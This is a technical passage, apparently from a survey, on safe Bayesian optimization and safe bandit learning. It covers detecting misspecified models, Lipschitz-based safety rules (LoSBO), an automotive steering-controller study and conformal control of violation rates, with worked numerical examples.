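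Averages can, given enough readings. The average of n readings exceeds the true value by more than r with probability at most exp(−nr²/2R²). To conclude that the toxicity is above the limit, with a false-alarm probability of at most δ, the clinic needs an average that exceeds the limit by R√(2 ln(1/δ)/n). If the true excess is Δ, the average will typically reach this level once

n ≥ 2R² ln(1/δ) / Δ².

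With R = 0.1, Δ = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, this is 37 readings, all of them taken at an unsafe dose. Even then the test misses the excess up to half the time, because the noise may pull the average down. Four times as many readings reduce the chance of a miss to 1%:

| Excess over the limit | Readings to detect it at least half the time | Readings to detect it 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
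| 0.05 | 37 | 148 |
| 0.01 | 922 | 3,685 |

These figures assume that the clinic tests once, after a planned number of readings. If the clinic can test after every reading, it needs a stricter threshold and therefore more readings. A test designed for exactly normal noise would need 22 readings instead of 37, but the number it needs also grows as R²/Δ².

Some violations never show up in the readings. In the first dose example, the true weight is 1.6 and the highest safe dose is 0.625. If the blood test always reads 10% low, the readings fit a weight of 1.44 perfectly at every dose. With enough data, the learner certifies doses up to 0.694, where the true toxicity is 1.11. The bias breaks the condition that the noise has mean zero, but no number of readings from the same instrument can reveal it.

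### What readings from the safe set cannot settle

Suppose two constraints, f and g, agree on every action in some set A but differ elsewhere, and the learner's model is right for f but wrong for g. While the learner plays only actions in A, its readings have the same distribution under both constraints, so any test of the model is equally likely to raise an alarm under either. If the user limits false alarms under f to 1%, the chance of a correct alarm under g is also at most 1% until the learner leaves A. The first reading that can distinguish f from g comes from outside A, and the action that produces it may be the first violation.

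Suppose there are two drugs, the second has a weight of 8, the user has entered S = 1, and all ten readings so far come from doses of 0.1 of the first drug. Those readings contain no information about the second drug, and the learner certifies a dose of 0.77 of it, which has a toxicity of about 6.

Engineers who identify unknown systems from data have long worked with this limit. Milanese and Novara (2004), in *Set Membership identification of nonlinear systems*, assume bounds on a function's slope and on the noise, then consider all functions that satisfy both bounds and fit the data. If no such function exists, the data refute the assumptions, but even if one does, later data may still refute them.

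Even when the data contradict the assumptions, they do not identify which assumption is false. Suppose the readings are 0.3 at a dose of 0.5 and 0.9 at a dose of 0.7. If no error exceeds 0.1, the true values differ by at least 0.4, so the slope must reach at least 2 somewhere between the two doses. If errors can be as large as 0.2, a slope of 1 is enough to explain the readings. A user who assumed a maximum slope of 1.5 and errors of at most 0.1 would know that at least one of these limits is wrong, but could not tell which.

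A loose noise bound can also keep the learner from noticing that its model is wrong. *Data-driven system analysis of nonlinear systems using polynomial approximation* (2021) warns that data may agree with a polynomial model either because the true function is a polynomial or because the data are too sparse and the noise bound is large enough to account for the difference between the function and the model.

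### Checks that work on safe readings

The potent-drug failure was detectable before the first overdose. If the weight is at most 1, the toxicity at a dose of 0.1 is at most 0.1, but the ten readings there averaged 0.8, a difference of 22 standard errors. The learner did not detect the failure because the ridge penalty had pulled its estimate down to 0.73, which is below the norm bound S. Comparing S with the unpenalized estimate, which is 8 with a margin of 0.96, exposes the error. This check takes almost no computation, and it can fail only where the readings provide little information about the weight, as with the untested second drug.

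The kernel version of this check computes the smallest norm of any function that fits the readings. Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler (2026), in *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence*, note that if the true function is outside the RKHS, this minimum grows without limit as the data become denser. For the bell-shaped function with an assumed length scale of 2, adding readings at −1 and 1 to the earlier three raises the minimum from 2.26 to about 5.3. A user who had entered B = 4 would then know that something was wrong. Noise weakens the check because it looks like roughness, and the calculation has to allow for it.

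Wenzel and colleagues go further and extrapolate the growth of the minimum to estimate the norm itself. But they assume noise-free and safe access to the function, which a safe learner doesn't have. Their method also doesn't cover the squared exponential kernel.

Residual tests compare each new reading with the model's prediction. *Event-Triggered Time-Varying Bayesian Optimization* (2022) uses one to detect that a function has changed. When a reading differs from the prediction by more than the model's error bound and the noise can explain, the algorithm discards its old data. *Event-Triggered Safe Bayesian Optimization on Quadcopters* (2023) combines this trigger with safe Bayesian optimization.

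Such a test would have detected the potent drug at the first safe reading, because the learner's upper bound on toxicity at a dose of 0.1 is 0.13 before it has any data. But if the function has not changed and the user's constants are wrong, the learner should not discard its data. With no data and S still at 1, it would certify a dose of 0.77, compared with 0.31 after the first overdose.

A learner that checks residuals one at a time can also miss a wrong function class. In the straight-line fit to the cubic curve, the model is off by 0.13 at one dose and 0.07 at the other, which is about the size of the noise. The clinic has to average the residuals at each dose to see the misfit.

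### A test for linearity

*Misspecified Linear Bandits* (Ghosh, Chowdhury and Gopalan, 2017) builds a test on such averages. With d features, the learner plays d + 1 different actions k times each. It computes a confidence ellipsoid from the first d actions and uses the ellipsoid to compute an interval for the value of the last action. It computes a second interval directly from the readings of that last action. If the intervals do not overlap, the learner concludes that the model isn't linear and switches to an algorithm that ignores the features. The chance of missing a deviation of size l falls roughly as exp(−kl²/2R²), so the number of readings needed again grows as R²/l².

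With one drug, the test needs only two doses. For the cubic curve with δ = 0.01 for each interval, and ignoring the ridge penalty, ten readings each at 0.5 and 0.9 are typically enough. At 0.25 and 0.5, the test needs about 300 readings per dose because the curve is nearly straight there. The clinic can safely run the test at 0.5 and 0.9, since the original rule certifies a dose of 0.9 after ten readings at 0.5. A learner that takes 1,000 readings at 0.5 and then jumps to the highest certified dose never makes the comparison.

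Ghosh and colleagues also tried the test on search-ranking data from Yahoo, grouped into 500 actions with 50 features. With 70 readings per action, the test detected the nonlinearity after 3,570 rounds of sampling. With only ten readings per action, it missed the nonlinearity, and the learner continued with the linear model.

The test assumes that deviations are widespread enough for almost any choice of d + 1 actions to reveal one. Ghosh and colleagues prove that this restriction matters, because any algorithm with near-optimal regret on linear problems plays some seemingly poor action only a few times. If that action is in fact the best, the algorithm keeps losing reward at a constant rate. For a safety constraint, the exceptional action could be the dangerous one. The test must also use only safe actions, so it can't detect a curve that bends only beyond the safe range.

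### Intersections and repeated readings

At every input, SafeOpt keeps the intersection of all confidence intervals so far, which it could use to detect a coverage failure. If coverage holds, the true value at that input lies in every interval, so an empty intersection means that coverage has failed. The pseudocode in Fiedler and colleagues' paper has no step for an empty intersection.

This alarm can be slow because each interval mixes the new readings with all the old ones. A learner that has 1,000 readings of the cubic curve at a dose of 0.5 and then moves to 0.9 would need about 250 readings there before its intervals for the slope stopped overlapping. Comparing the averages at the two doses directly would typically take two readings.

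Intersecting the intervals also prevents the learner from becoming more cautious. Before any data, the potent drug's interval ends at 1.30. Intersection can never raise this upper end, so the learner certifies a dose of 0.77 despite the ten high readings. One reading at that dose then empties the intersection, but the patient has already received six times the toxic limit.

Repeated readings at a known safe action are useful mainly for checking the noise. If the noise is normal, fifty readings are enough to estimate its standard deviation to within about 10%. A correlation of 0.9 between successive errors, which can invalidate the confidence set, is obvious within 100 readings. If the clinic knows the exact toxicity of a baseline dose, as Chaudhary and Kalathil assume, it can also detect the blood test that reads 10% low. At a baseline toxicity of 0.5, the bias is 0.05, and detecting it takes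 about 37 readings, all at a safe dose. These readings don't show how noisy the measurements are at other doses or what shape the constraint has, and they can easily miss rare errors.

### Is anyone building such tests into safe learning?

Recent work seems to offer no online test that covers all the assumptions behind a per-round guarantee. The 2026 review of Bayesian optimization for control discusses heuristic choices of β and wrong kernel parameters, but its section on safe methods describes no test for misspecification. *Detecting Model Misspecification in Bayesian Inverse Problems via Variational Gradient Descent* (2025) presents a general method for detecting that a statistical model is wrong without holding out data. The method is not designed for a learner that must choose safe actions, and the paper leaves open how to identify which part of the model is wrong. Other methods, which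 *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies* (2026) summarizes, make the safe set more conservative when violations become too frequent, so they need violations before they can adjust.

Several of the simpler checks could easily be added to existing algorithms, such as comparing the unpenalized estimate with S, averaging the residuals at each action, and stopping if an intersection is empty. Each check needs its own allowance for false alarms, and the user has to decide beforehand what the learner should do after an alarm. The obvious choice is to return to the known safe action, because its safety does not depend on the model that has just failed.

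## Can safety rest on assumptions that an engineer can check?

Fiedler and colleagues propose that the safety of new actions should not depend on the statistical model either. In their algorithm, Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization (LoSBO), a Gaussian process still suggests which input to try next, but a separate rule determines which inputs are safe. For this rule, the user supplies a Lipschitz constant L, which limits how fast the function can change, and a noise limit E, which no measurement error may exceed in size. Fiedler and colleagues chose these two numbers because they think safety should depend only on assumptions that practitioners can interpret and connect to what they already know about their system.

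### A safety rule without a statistical model

Suppose the learner has tried an input x_t and obtained the reading y_t = f(x_t) + η_t, and safety requires f(x) ≥ h. LoSBO then admits every input x for which

y_t − E − L · d(x_t, x) ≥ h,

where d is the distance between the two inputs. It also keeps all the inputs it admitted earlier.

The proof is a short induction. The starting inputs are safe by assumption. Suppose that all inputs admitted so far are safe, so the learner's next trial x_t is safe too. The error in y_t is at most E, so f(x_t) is at least y_t − E. Between x_t and x, the function can fall by at most L · d(x_t, x). Therefore

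f(x) ≥ f(x_t) − L · d(x_t, x) ≥ y_t − E − L · d(x_t, x) ≥ h,

and every newly admitted input is safe as well.

This guarantee is deterministic, with no δ, and holds for every possible sequence of readings as long as L and E are correct. The proof doesn't use the kernel, the norm bound B or the multiplier β, so a wrong value for any of them can't cause a violation. It can only make the learner choose poorly among safe inputs. The user can therefore adjust β or refit the length scale during the run, whereas the same changes could invalidate SafeOpt's guarantee.

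The original SafeOpt also needs L, but it subtracts L · d from the Gaussian process's lower bound, whereas LoSBO subtracts it from y_t − E. LoSBO therefore doesn't need SafeOpt's assumptions about the kernel and the norm. But it must assume that the noise never exceeds E, which is stronger than assuming sub-Gaussian noise, because sub-Gaussian noise can be unbounded.

Fiedler and colleagues point out that the same proof works if the noise limit varies with the input and over time, which helps if a sensor is less accurate at high settings. It also works if the user replaces L · d with another continuous, increasing function of distance that is zero at distance zero. This covers some functions that are too steep at a point for any finite L, but not a sudden jump.

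### How far one reading reaches

Suppose an engineer tunes a controller setting x and requires a performance of at least h = 0. The true performance is 1 − 2x, so settings up to 0.5 are safe and the correct Lipschitz constant is 2. The noise limit is E = 0.1. A reading of 1.0 at x = 0 admits settings up to (1.0 − 0.1)/2 = 0.45. Two mistakes change this result:

| Case | Reading at x = 0 | Highest admitted setting | True performance there |
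|---|---|---|---|
| L and E correct | 1.0 | 0.45 | 0.1 |
| L = 1, half the true value | 1.0 | 0.90 | −0.8 |
| Reading too high by 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.70 | −0.4 |

If the measurement error exceeds E, performance at an admitted setting can fall below the threshold by at most the excess, which is 0.4 here. Underestimating L can cause a larger shortfall when the reading is good, because the learner may then move further from the starting point. If L is set to half its true value, the shortfall can be as large as y − E − h.

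A wrong L does not always cause a violation. If the true performance were 1 − x², the steepest slope for settings between 0 and 1 would again be 2. With L = 1 and no noise, the learner would go to 0.90 and then to 0.99, both safe, because the curve is steep only near the limit, where the learner's steps are small. A run without violations is therefore weak evidence that L was correct.

Because LoSBO never removes an input, a reading that is too high also has a lasting effect. In the third case, suppose the learner next tries 0.45 and reads 0.1. The two readings differ by 1.4, although L and E allow a difference of at most 2 × 0.45 + 2 × 0.1 = 1.1, so at least one of the constants must be wrong. The published pseudocode doesn't check for this, though the check would be easy to add, and inputs up to 0.70 remain in the safe set.

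The cubic toxicity curve from the discussion of nonlinear constraints shows the benefit of LoSBO's rule. In that example, a straight-line model certified a dose of 1.57 after 1,000 readings at 0.5, although the highest safe dose was 1. Suppose doses up to 1.5 are available, so the steepest slope is 4.45, and no measurement error exceeds 0.1. LoSBO's rule, written for an upper limit, never admits a dose above 0.66 from any number of readings at 0.5. To go further, the learner has to take readings at higher doses. If it always takes the highest admitted dose and the noise is zero, seven readings are enough to admit a dose of 0.94. The highest admitted dose then gradually approaches 0.95, where the toxicity is 0.9 and the 0.1 allowance for noise takes up the remaining margin.

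### Tests on synthetic functions

Fiedler and colleagues also tested LoSBO in the comparison described earlier, which used 100 random functions, with 10,000 runs per function and 20 evaluations per run. The noise was uniform between −0.01 and 0.01. They gave SafeOpt the true norm and δ = 0.01, and set β = 2 for LoSBO, where β only guides the search. They gave both algorithms a Lipschitz constant 10% above the steepest slope of the true function.

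LoSBO used E = 0.02, twice the largest possible error. Setting E to 0.01 would have been enough for safety, but a safe input near the threshold could then give a reading below it. On a real machine, this false alarm might trigger a costly emergency stop. Doubling E makes the safe set smaller, but it prevents these false alarms because every admitted input then lies above the threshold by at least the largest possible error.

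| | SafeOpt with the true norm | LoSBO |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with a violation | 0% | 0% |
| Runs that never started exploring | 30.40% | 0.018% |
| Final performance | 82.45% | 90.90% |

On this performance scale, 0% is the safety threshold and 100% is the function's best value. Fiedler and colleagues attribute LoSBO's advantage to its optimism. The low β that made SafeOpt unsafe only makes LoSBO explore more aggressively.

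The starting points probably helped LoSBO as well. Fiedler and colleagues drew them from an interval around the maximum in which the function exceeds the threshold by at least E. From there, the learner could reach the maximum without crossing a region where LoSBO's noise margin would stop it.

They also ran tests with a wrong model. When the assumed length scale was four times the true one, SafeOpt violated the threshold. The paper gives a violation rate of 12.57% over all runs, but 943 violations in 10,000 runs (9.43%) for the worst function. At least one of these figures must be wrong, because the worst function can't have a lower rate than the average. SafeOpt's performance seemed to suffer more than LoSBO's. Both performed considerably worse with a length scale of one-fifth the true value. Using the wrong type of kernel with the right length scale made little difference.

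These experiments provide good evidence that LoSBO explores well, but little evidence about its safety in practice. LoSBO was given a valid L, computed from the function it was supposed to learn about, and a noise limit E twice as large as necessary. The theorem already rules out violations under these conditions. Fiedler and colleagues tested SafeOpt with a norm bound at a quarter of the true value, but they did not run LoSBO with a wrong L or E. A fair comparison of the two sets of assumptions would require that test.

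### A variant for more than a few settings

SafeOpt and LoSBO both search a grid of candidate inputs, which becomes impractical beyond about three dimensions. Fiedler and colleagues' second algorithm, LoS-GP-UCB, avoids the grid. Its safe set begins with the starting inputs, and each reading y adds a ball of radius (y − E − h)/L around the tested input. The algorithm uses standard optimization software to search each ball separately for the input with the highest upper confidence bound. In one dimension, it performed slightly worse than LoSBO but better than SafeOpt. Fiedler and colleagues also tried it on standard test functions with up to ten dimensions. Restricting the search to this safe set would also make many other Bayesian optimization methods safe, if L and E are correct.

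### A steering controller on a test track

Menn, Pelizzari and colleagues (2025) applied the approach to a real car in *Lipschitz Safe Bayesian Optimization for Automotive Control*. They tuned as many as three parameters of a controller that steers a self-driving vehicle along a planned path. The first safety constraint required the car to stay within 2 meters of the path. The second limited its yaw rate, or how fast it turns about its vertical axis, to 0.2 radians per second after a simulated disturbance on a straight. Their algorithm, MCLoSBO, extends LoSBO to several constraints by allowing a parameter setting only if it passes the test for every constraint.

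The rule printed in the paper contains an error that could admit unsafe settings if the rule is implemented as written. It measures the distance from any input in the previous safe set, but the proof requires the distance from the input where the learner took the reading.

In simulation, Menn and colleagues compared MCLoSBO with SafeOpt-MC, a version of SafeOpt for several constraints. They tuned one, two or three parameters, with 100 runs per setting, and neither algorithm violated a constraint. Standard MCLoSBO performed about as well as SafeOpt-MC. A version that chose the next parameters while the car was still on its current lap did better with two and three parameters.

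With zero violations in 100 runs, the true violation rate could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. All the runs started from the same baseline controller on the same simulated track, so they provide little information about other cars or tasks. SafeOpt-MC had no violations either, so the study can't show that the Lipschitz rule prevented any. The kernel settings may have been good enough for SafeOpt-MC, or the task may have been too easy to cause violations. The result does show that the Lipschitz rule need not reduce performance.

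The constants were probably cautious. In the simulations, the yaw constraint had L = 3 and E = 0.1, with each parameter scaled to run from 0 to 1. Even a car that didn't yaw at all would be only 0.2 below the limit. If the constants apply to the yaw rate in radians per second, a single lap could extend the safe set by at most (0.2 − 0.1)/3 ≈ 0.033, or about 3% of a parameter's range.

Menn and colleagues then tuned an Opel Astra on a test track, first adjusting one parameter over 15 iterations, then all three over 13. They observed no violations, and the tracking objective improved by 70% in the first experiment and by another 28% in the second. They later found in the logs that faults in the communication protocol had corrupted some of the readings. They describe the method as robust to these errors, but a transmission fault can be of any size. If one exceeded E, the guarantee did not cover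 that experiment, and the absence of violations would be due to slack in the constants or to luck.

### Are L and E any easier to know?

Tokmak and colleagues object that L and the noise limit are also unknown, and that estimating L is about as hard as estimating an RKHS norm. The data can't determine either L or the norm. The steepest slope between two measured inputs is only a lower limit on L, because the function may be steeper elsewhere. Fiedler and colleagues agree that a learner can't safely estimate L from its own trials, since those trials already have to be safe.

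Fiedler and colleagues reply that an engineer can assess what L and E mean. L describes how sensitive the system is to a change in its settings, and E describes how large a measurement error can be. Their 2025 paper suggests deriving L from physical knowledge or a detailed simulation, and leaves practitioners to judge in each case whether the assumptions are realistic. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning*, a later review with some of the same authors, concedes that finding an upper limit on L "is not trivial" in practice.

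In the automotive study, Menn and colleagues estimated L for the simulations from a grid of points and domain knowledge. For the yaw constraint, they used L = 3 in simulation but 1.5 on the real car, where they relied on expert knowledge and what they had learned from the simulations. Both values may have been adequate, but a factor-of-two difference in L was enough to cause a serious violation in the controller example, and Menn and colleagues note that there is always a gap between simulation and reality.

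Still, L seems easier to judge than B. The tiny ripple that outweighed the main curve in the RKHS norm has a slope of at most 0.6% of the main curve's height per length scale. An engineer who overlooks the ripple would be badly wrong about B but only slightly wrong about L. L also doesn't depend on a kernel, so experience from one project is more likely to help in the next.

This advantage disappears for a linear constraint, because the steepest slope of θ∗ᵀx is exactly ‖θ∗‖, and choosing L is then the same as choosing the norm bound S. But bounding the slope also works for constraints that aren't linear. In the potent-drug example, where the true weight was 8 and the user assumed 1, a noise-free reading of 0.8 at a dose of 0.1 would admit doses up to 0.2 with E = 0.1. The toxicity at 0.2 is 1.6, which is unsafe but far better than the 4.06 under the ridge estimate. A reading at dose zero,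 however, would admit doses up to 0.9, where the toxicity is 7.2.

A single L for the whole range can also be very restrictive. Tokmak and colleagues observe that performance often changes most abruptly near or beyond the boundary of the safe region. If L has to be large enough to cover those changes, the learner must take small steps everywhere. A user who chooses L for the smooth region alone needs some other reason to believe that the learner will stay there.

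### Noise without a limit

Even normally distributed noise has no upper limit, so in many applications E can only be a value that errors rarely exceed. The guarantee then becomes probabilistic again. If E is three standard deviations, each reading has a 0.135% chance of an error that exceeds E in the dangerous direction. The chance of at least one such error is 2.7% over 20 readings and 12.6% over 100. Not every such error leads to a violation, because the function usually falls more slowly than L allows. But later readings do not average the error away, because LoSBO keeps every input that any reading has admitted as safe.

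To keep the chance of any excessive error below 1% over 20 readings, E must be about 3.3 standard deviations if the noise is normal and about 7.5 if it follows a Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom. In the earlier dose example, the stray blood tests of ±50 would require an E of 50. The toxicity limit there is 1, so the safety rule could not admit a new dose based on any ordinary reading. If the user can simulate the noise, the scenario-based noise bounds could supply a value for E, but their failure probability would then also apply to the safety rule.

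When the noise is sub-Gaussian, the user could instead take a number of readings fixed in advance at one input, average them, and bound the error of the average. With R = 0.1 and 100 readings, the probability that the average is more than 0.039 too high is at most 0.05%. This takes more trials and needs the noise constant R again, but the safety rule still doesn't need a kernel or a norm bound.

### The lost exploration guarantee

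SafeOpt comes with a proof that, under its assumptions, it approaches the best input it can safely reach. The proof depends on how the Gaussian process and the safety rule interact, so it doesn't carry over to LoSBO. If the process wrongly predicts low values near the edge of the safe set, LoSBO may not take the readings there that would extend the set. Fiedler and colleagues suspect that such cases exist, although they encountered none in their experiments. They argue that the user can respond to poor exploration by changing β, which doesn't compromise safety in LoSBO. Giving up SafeOpt's exploration guarantee seems reasonable for a system where a violation means injury or a wrecked machine, because that guarantee concerns only performance.

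### Why some assumption always remains

A better rule would still need L and E, or something in their place, because readings alone can't rule out a function that is unsafe at the next input, as the straight line and the cubic curve showed. Even the safety of the starting inputs is an assumption, since the learner has not tested them beforehand.

*Safe Linear Stochastic Bandits* (Khezeli and Bitar, 2020) also points out, for linear problems, that no policy can guarantee safety for an arbitrary threshold without additional assumptions. In its setting, the reward must stay above a threshold b, and the learner has a baseline action whose reward is known to be at least b₀, with b₀ > b. The difference b₀ − b is the margin the learner has for exploration. If the unknown weight vector has norm at most S, the reward changes by at most S per unit of distance, so every available action within (b₀ −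 b)/S of the baseline is safe. This rule has the same form as LoSBO's, with S in place of L and a known value in place of a noisy reading.

Khezeli and Bitar also show how to replace the assumption of a tested baseline. A user can take any action x₀ and use −S‖x₀‖, the worst reward that the norm bound allows, as b₀. The learner then doesn't need earlier experience with a safe action, but its safety depends entirely on S, and the threshold has to be lower than this worst case. LoSBO also replaces assumptions, using a limit on the noise instead of the kernel and B, and relying on L alone to bound values between readings. Whether that makes a particular system safer depends on whether its engineers know its steepest response and largest measurement error better than they know its RKHS norm.

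## Can observed violations be used to correct a wrong model?

With the methods discussed so far, an unsafe action means the guarantee has failed. If a few unsafe actions are tolerable, the learner can instead become more cautious after each one. It then needs neither a norm bound nor a Lipschitz constant, but the guarantee is weaker because it only limits how often violations occur.

### Widening the interval after a miss

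Online conformal prediction uses feedback on a model's past predictions to calibrate its uncertainty. Suppose a utility predicts an interval for each day's electricity demand and wants to miss on about 10% of days. After every miss it widens the next interval by 0.9 megawatts, and after every hit it narrows the next one by 0.1. Over T days with M misses, the width changes by 0.9M − 0.1(T − M) = M − 0.1T. If the interval is 5 megawatts wider after 1,000 days than at the start, there were exactly 105 misses, or 10.5%. The width can't drift far, because very wide intervals hardly ever miss and very narrow ones nearly always do. The share of misses therefore settles near 10%, however bad the model is.

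Zhang, Park and Simeone (2023), in *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction*, apply this idea to SafeOpt. Their learner may try an input x if μ_t(x) − β_t σ_t(x) ≥ h, or if x belongs to the starting set Z_0. The radius β_t no longer comes from B and R. It depends on a running score of excess violations,

a_{t+1} = a_t + η(err_t − α_algo),

where err_t is 1 if the action in round t was unsafe and 0 otherwise. The step size η has nothing to do with the noise η_t. The radius is

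β_t = Φ⁻¹( (1 + a_t)/2 ),

where Φ⁻¹ is the quantile function of the standard normal distribution, and scores below 0 or above 1 count as 0 or 1. At a score of 0 or less, β_t is zero and the learner applies no safety margin. At a score of 1 or more, β_t is infinite and only the starting set remains.

The user chooses the number of rounds T and the acceptable violation rate α. For a starting score of 0, these determine

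α_algo = (Tα − 1 − 1/η) / (T − 1).

With T = 50, α = 0.1 and η = 2, α_algo is 1/14. A violation then raises the score by about 1.86, and a safe round lowers it by about 0.14. A run might begin like this:

| Round | Score before the round | β_t | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | Violation |
| 2 | 1.86 | Infinite | Safe |
| 3 to 8 | 1.71 falling to 1.00 | Infinite | Safe |
| 9 | 0.86 | 1.47 | Safe |
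| 10 | 0.71 | 1.07 | Safe |
| 11 | 0.57 | 0.79 | Violation |
| 12 | 2.43 | Infinite | Safe |

After the second violation, the learner has to stay in the starting set until round 23. If the model were so bad that every attempt to leave the starting set was unsafe, the violations would occur in rounds 1, 9, 23 and 37. The learner would spend the other 46 rounds on inputs it already knew to be safe.

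The violations change how cautious the learner is, but they don't correct its model. Updating the Gaussian process with the new readings removes an input that proved unsafe from the safe set, but leaves the kernel and its length scale unchanged. β_t also doesn't settle at a value that would restore coverage. For the earlier test functions of norm 10, it would have to stay above 10, but in this run it is either below 1.5 or infinite. A smaller step size allows finer adjustments but leads to more violations. With T = 100 and η = 0.2, the learner returns to the starting set only after six violations in a row, starting from a score of 0.

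### What the rate guarantee covers

If the learner can observe without noise whether each action was safe, at most a fraction α of the T rounds will be unsafe. This guarantee has no failure probability δ and holds for every constraint function under which the starting set is safe.

The proof depends only on the last violation. The score just before it was below 1, since otherwise the learner would have been in the starting set, so there were fewer than 1/η + α_algo(T − 1) earlier violations. Adding the last one gives a total below 1 + 1/η + α_algo(T − 1), which equals Tα, or five in the example. This argument requires α_algo to be at least 0, so with η = 2 and a starting score of 0, α must be at least 1.5/T. Zhang and colleagues state their theorem for every α above 0, which is too broad.

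The guarantee applies only to the full run. In the table, two of the first 11 rounds were unsafe, so a user who stopped there would have a violation rate of 18%.

Violations can also cluster, because safe rounds lower the score and leave room for later violations. With T = 1,000, α = 0.01 and η = 2, the score is about −16.8 after 990 safe rounds, and the learner could then make nine unsafe choices in a row while β_t stays at zero. A designer could prevent this by never letting the score fall below 0. The guarantee would still hold, since the change only makes the learner more cautious.

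The theorem doesn't cover the input that the algorithm recommends at the end either, because it counts only the inputs tried during the run. Zhang and colleagues select the recommended input from the safe set after round T, when β may be zero. If a factory adopted an unsafe recommendation, every later round would be a violation. With noiseless feedback, the user can avoid this by choosing an input that has already been tried and found safe.

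### When the learner can't see its violations

With noisy readings, err_t is unknown, and confirming a small violation can take dozens of readings at one action. Zhang and colleagues therefore count every doubtful reading as a violation. They set err_t = 1 whenever the reading is below h + c, where the allowance c is large enough that the noise in a reading exceeds it with probability at most 1 − (1−δ)^(1/T). With 25 rounds and δ = 0.1, this is 0.42% per round. With probability at least 1−δ, the learner then misses no violation, and the true violation rate is at most α.

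The user has to know an upper bound on the probability of large errors, and the errors must be independent across rounds. The errors may be heavy-tailed, but c then has to be larger. For 25 rounds and δ = 0.1, c is about 2.6 standard deviations for normal errors and about 6.2 times the scale for errors from a Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom.

A user who doesn't know the tail can estimate it from recorded errors, using an inequality from the paper. But the estimate has to be accurate to within 0.42 percentage points, which takes about 85,000 recorded errors for 95% confidence.

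The allowance also causes false alarms. Suppose the noise is normal with standard deviation 0.1, so c is 0.26, and the true value at the starting input is 0.2 above the threshold. About 74% of the readings there would count as violations. The score would keep rising while the learner stayed at this safe input, and the learner would probably never leave. The published proof wrongly assumes that the count stops growing once the learner returns to the starting set. The guarantee still holds, because false alarms only add caution and the argument about the last violation remains valid.

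### Tests against SafeOpt

Zhang and colleagues compared their method only with SafeOpt. In the synthetic tests, the constraint had an RKHS norm of 1.69. To simulate a wrong model, they gave both algorithms a length scale three times the true one. They ran each noiseless setting 1,000 times.

With 50 rounds and α = 0.3, SafeOpt's violation rate was above 30% for much of the run, even though its norm bound was correct for the true kernel. The conformal method's violation rate stayed below 30% throughout. The conformal method reached 97.5% of the best safe value by round 20, while SafeOpt reached 94.5% by round 25.

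With 20 rounds, α = 0.1, and the right kernel and norm bound, SafeOpt had no violations and reached about 83% of the best value, compared with 84.5% for the conformal method. With the wrong length scale, the conformal method reached about 87.5%, and SafeOpt reached a higher value but was unsafe in more than 10% of its rounds.

The 20-round test provides little evidence about gradual adaptation. If the starting score was 0, α_algo was only 0.026, and a single violation in any of the first 19 rounds would have confined the learner to the starting set for the rest of the run. The method met its guarantee through this restriction.

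The noisy tests had 25 rounds, with α = 0.1 and δ = 0.1. The conformal method met its requirement at every noise level. With the wrong length scale, SafeOpt met its own requirement of no violations only when the noise variance was at least 0.1, because more noise widens its intervals. A simulated chemical reactor gave a similar result.

In a test on movie ratings, a recommendation counted as unsafe if the user rated the film below 4 out of 5. SafeOpt made some unsafe recommendations, while the conformal method kept the share of unsafe recommendations below each target.

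These comparisons allow SafeOpt no violations but allow the conformal method a violation rate of 10% or 30%. The theorem already implies that the conformal method will stay within its limit, so the useful finding is that its performance was competitive.

### Comparing a treatment with one the patient didn't get

Sometimes even a noisy observation of the constraint value is impossible. Suppose a trial requires that a new drug lower each patient's blood pressure nearly as much as standard care would have. The clinic can measure a patient's blood pressure after the new drug, but not what it would have been under standard care. *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies* (2026) extends the conformal method to this case.

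The clinic splits its records of standard care in two. It uses one part to train a predictor and the other to measure how far actual results exceed the predictions. With 199 patients in the second part and an error rate of ε = 0.01, it takes the second-largest of these differences and adds it to the prediction for each new patient to get an upper bound. The result under standard care will exceed this bound with probability at most 1%, if the new patient is comparable to the earlier ones. If the populations differ, the clinic can give more weight to records that resemble the new patients, but the weights must be correct.

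The new drug counts as safe for a patient if its result is at least this bound minus a tolerance. Because the bound itself can be wrong, the algorithm targets a stricter violation rate, α′ = (α − ε)/(1 − ε). For α = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, α′ is about 0.091. This formula assumes the two kinds of error are independent. Without that assumption, the target should be α − ε = 0.09. The theorem in the paper also states that each round is safe with probability 1−α, but the conformal update limits only the share of violations over the run.

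In tests with α = 0.1 and ten random seeds on the reactor simulator and the movie data, violations stayed below the target. Most of the violations the algorithm counted were not real, because the bound was cautious. In a sensitivity test with wrong weights, the bound lost its coverage.

The paper's example of a blood pressure trial sets α = 0.01, which would require a large trial. With a starting score of 0, ε = 0.005, and the step size from the experiments, η = 0.2, α_algo is negative if the trial has fewer than about 1,200 patients.

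### Constraints that were soft from the start

Other methods do not aim for per-round safety. Zhou and Ji (2022), in *On Kernelized Multi-Armed Bandits with Constraints*, study soft constraints, such as allowing a cloud service to exceed its latency limit on up to 5% of jobs. A positive constraint value is a violation. Their algorithm, CKB, maximizes the estimated reward minus a weight times the estimated constraint value. The weight rises after rounds in which the estimated constraint value is positive and falls after rounds in which it is negative.

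Two variants, CKB-UCB and CKB-Rand, do not need a known safe action. CKB-UCB uses the most favorable plausible value of the constraint, whereas a safe learner uses the least favorable. CKB-Rand adds a random multiple of the standard deviation to each estimate.

As with long-term constraints, the theory limits only the sum of the constraint values over the run. For common kernels, this sum grows more slowly than the number of rounds T, and a small built-in slack can reduce it to zero. The theory still assumes known norm bounds and sub-Gaussian noise, so it gives no guarantee when the model is wrong.

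Zhou and Ji nevertheless tested CKB on heavy-tailed data, the prices of 29 stocks from 2016 to 2019. In 10,000 rounds, CKB-Rand violated the constraint in 21 rounds on average (0.21%) and CKB-UCB in 47 (0.47%). Both had much lower regret than the baselines, StageOpt and SGP-UCB, which are kernel algorithms designed for per-round safety. Zhou and Ji conclude that CKB seems more robust to heavy-tailed noise.

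This conclusion concerns reward more than safety. The text gives no violation counts for the baselines, so it doesn't show whether heavy tails broke their per-round guarantees. The low counts for CKB may also reflect an easy task. On light-sensor data without heavy tails, CKB-UCB had no violations, but CKB-Rand averaged 38. The paper reports this average over 1,000 rounds but describes the trials as 10,000 rounds long. Either way, there were more violations than with the heavy-tailed stock prices.

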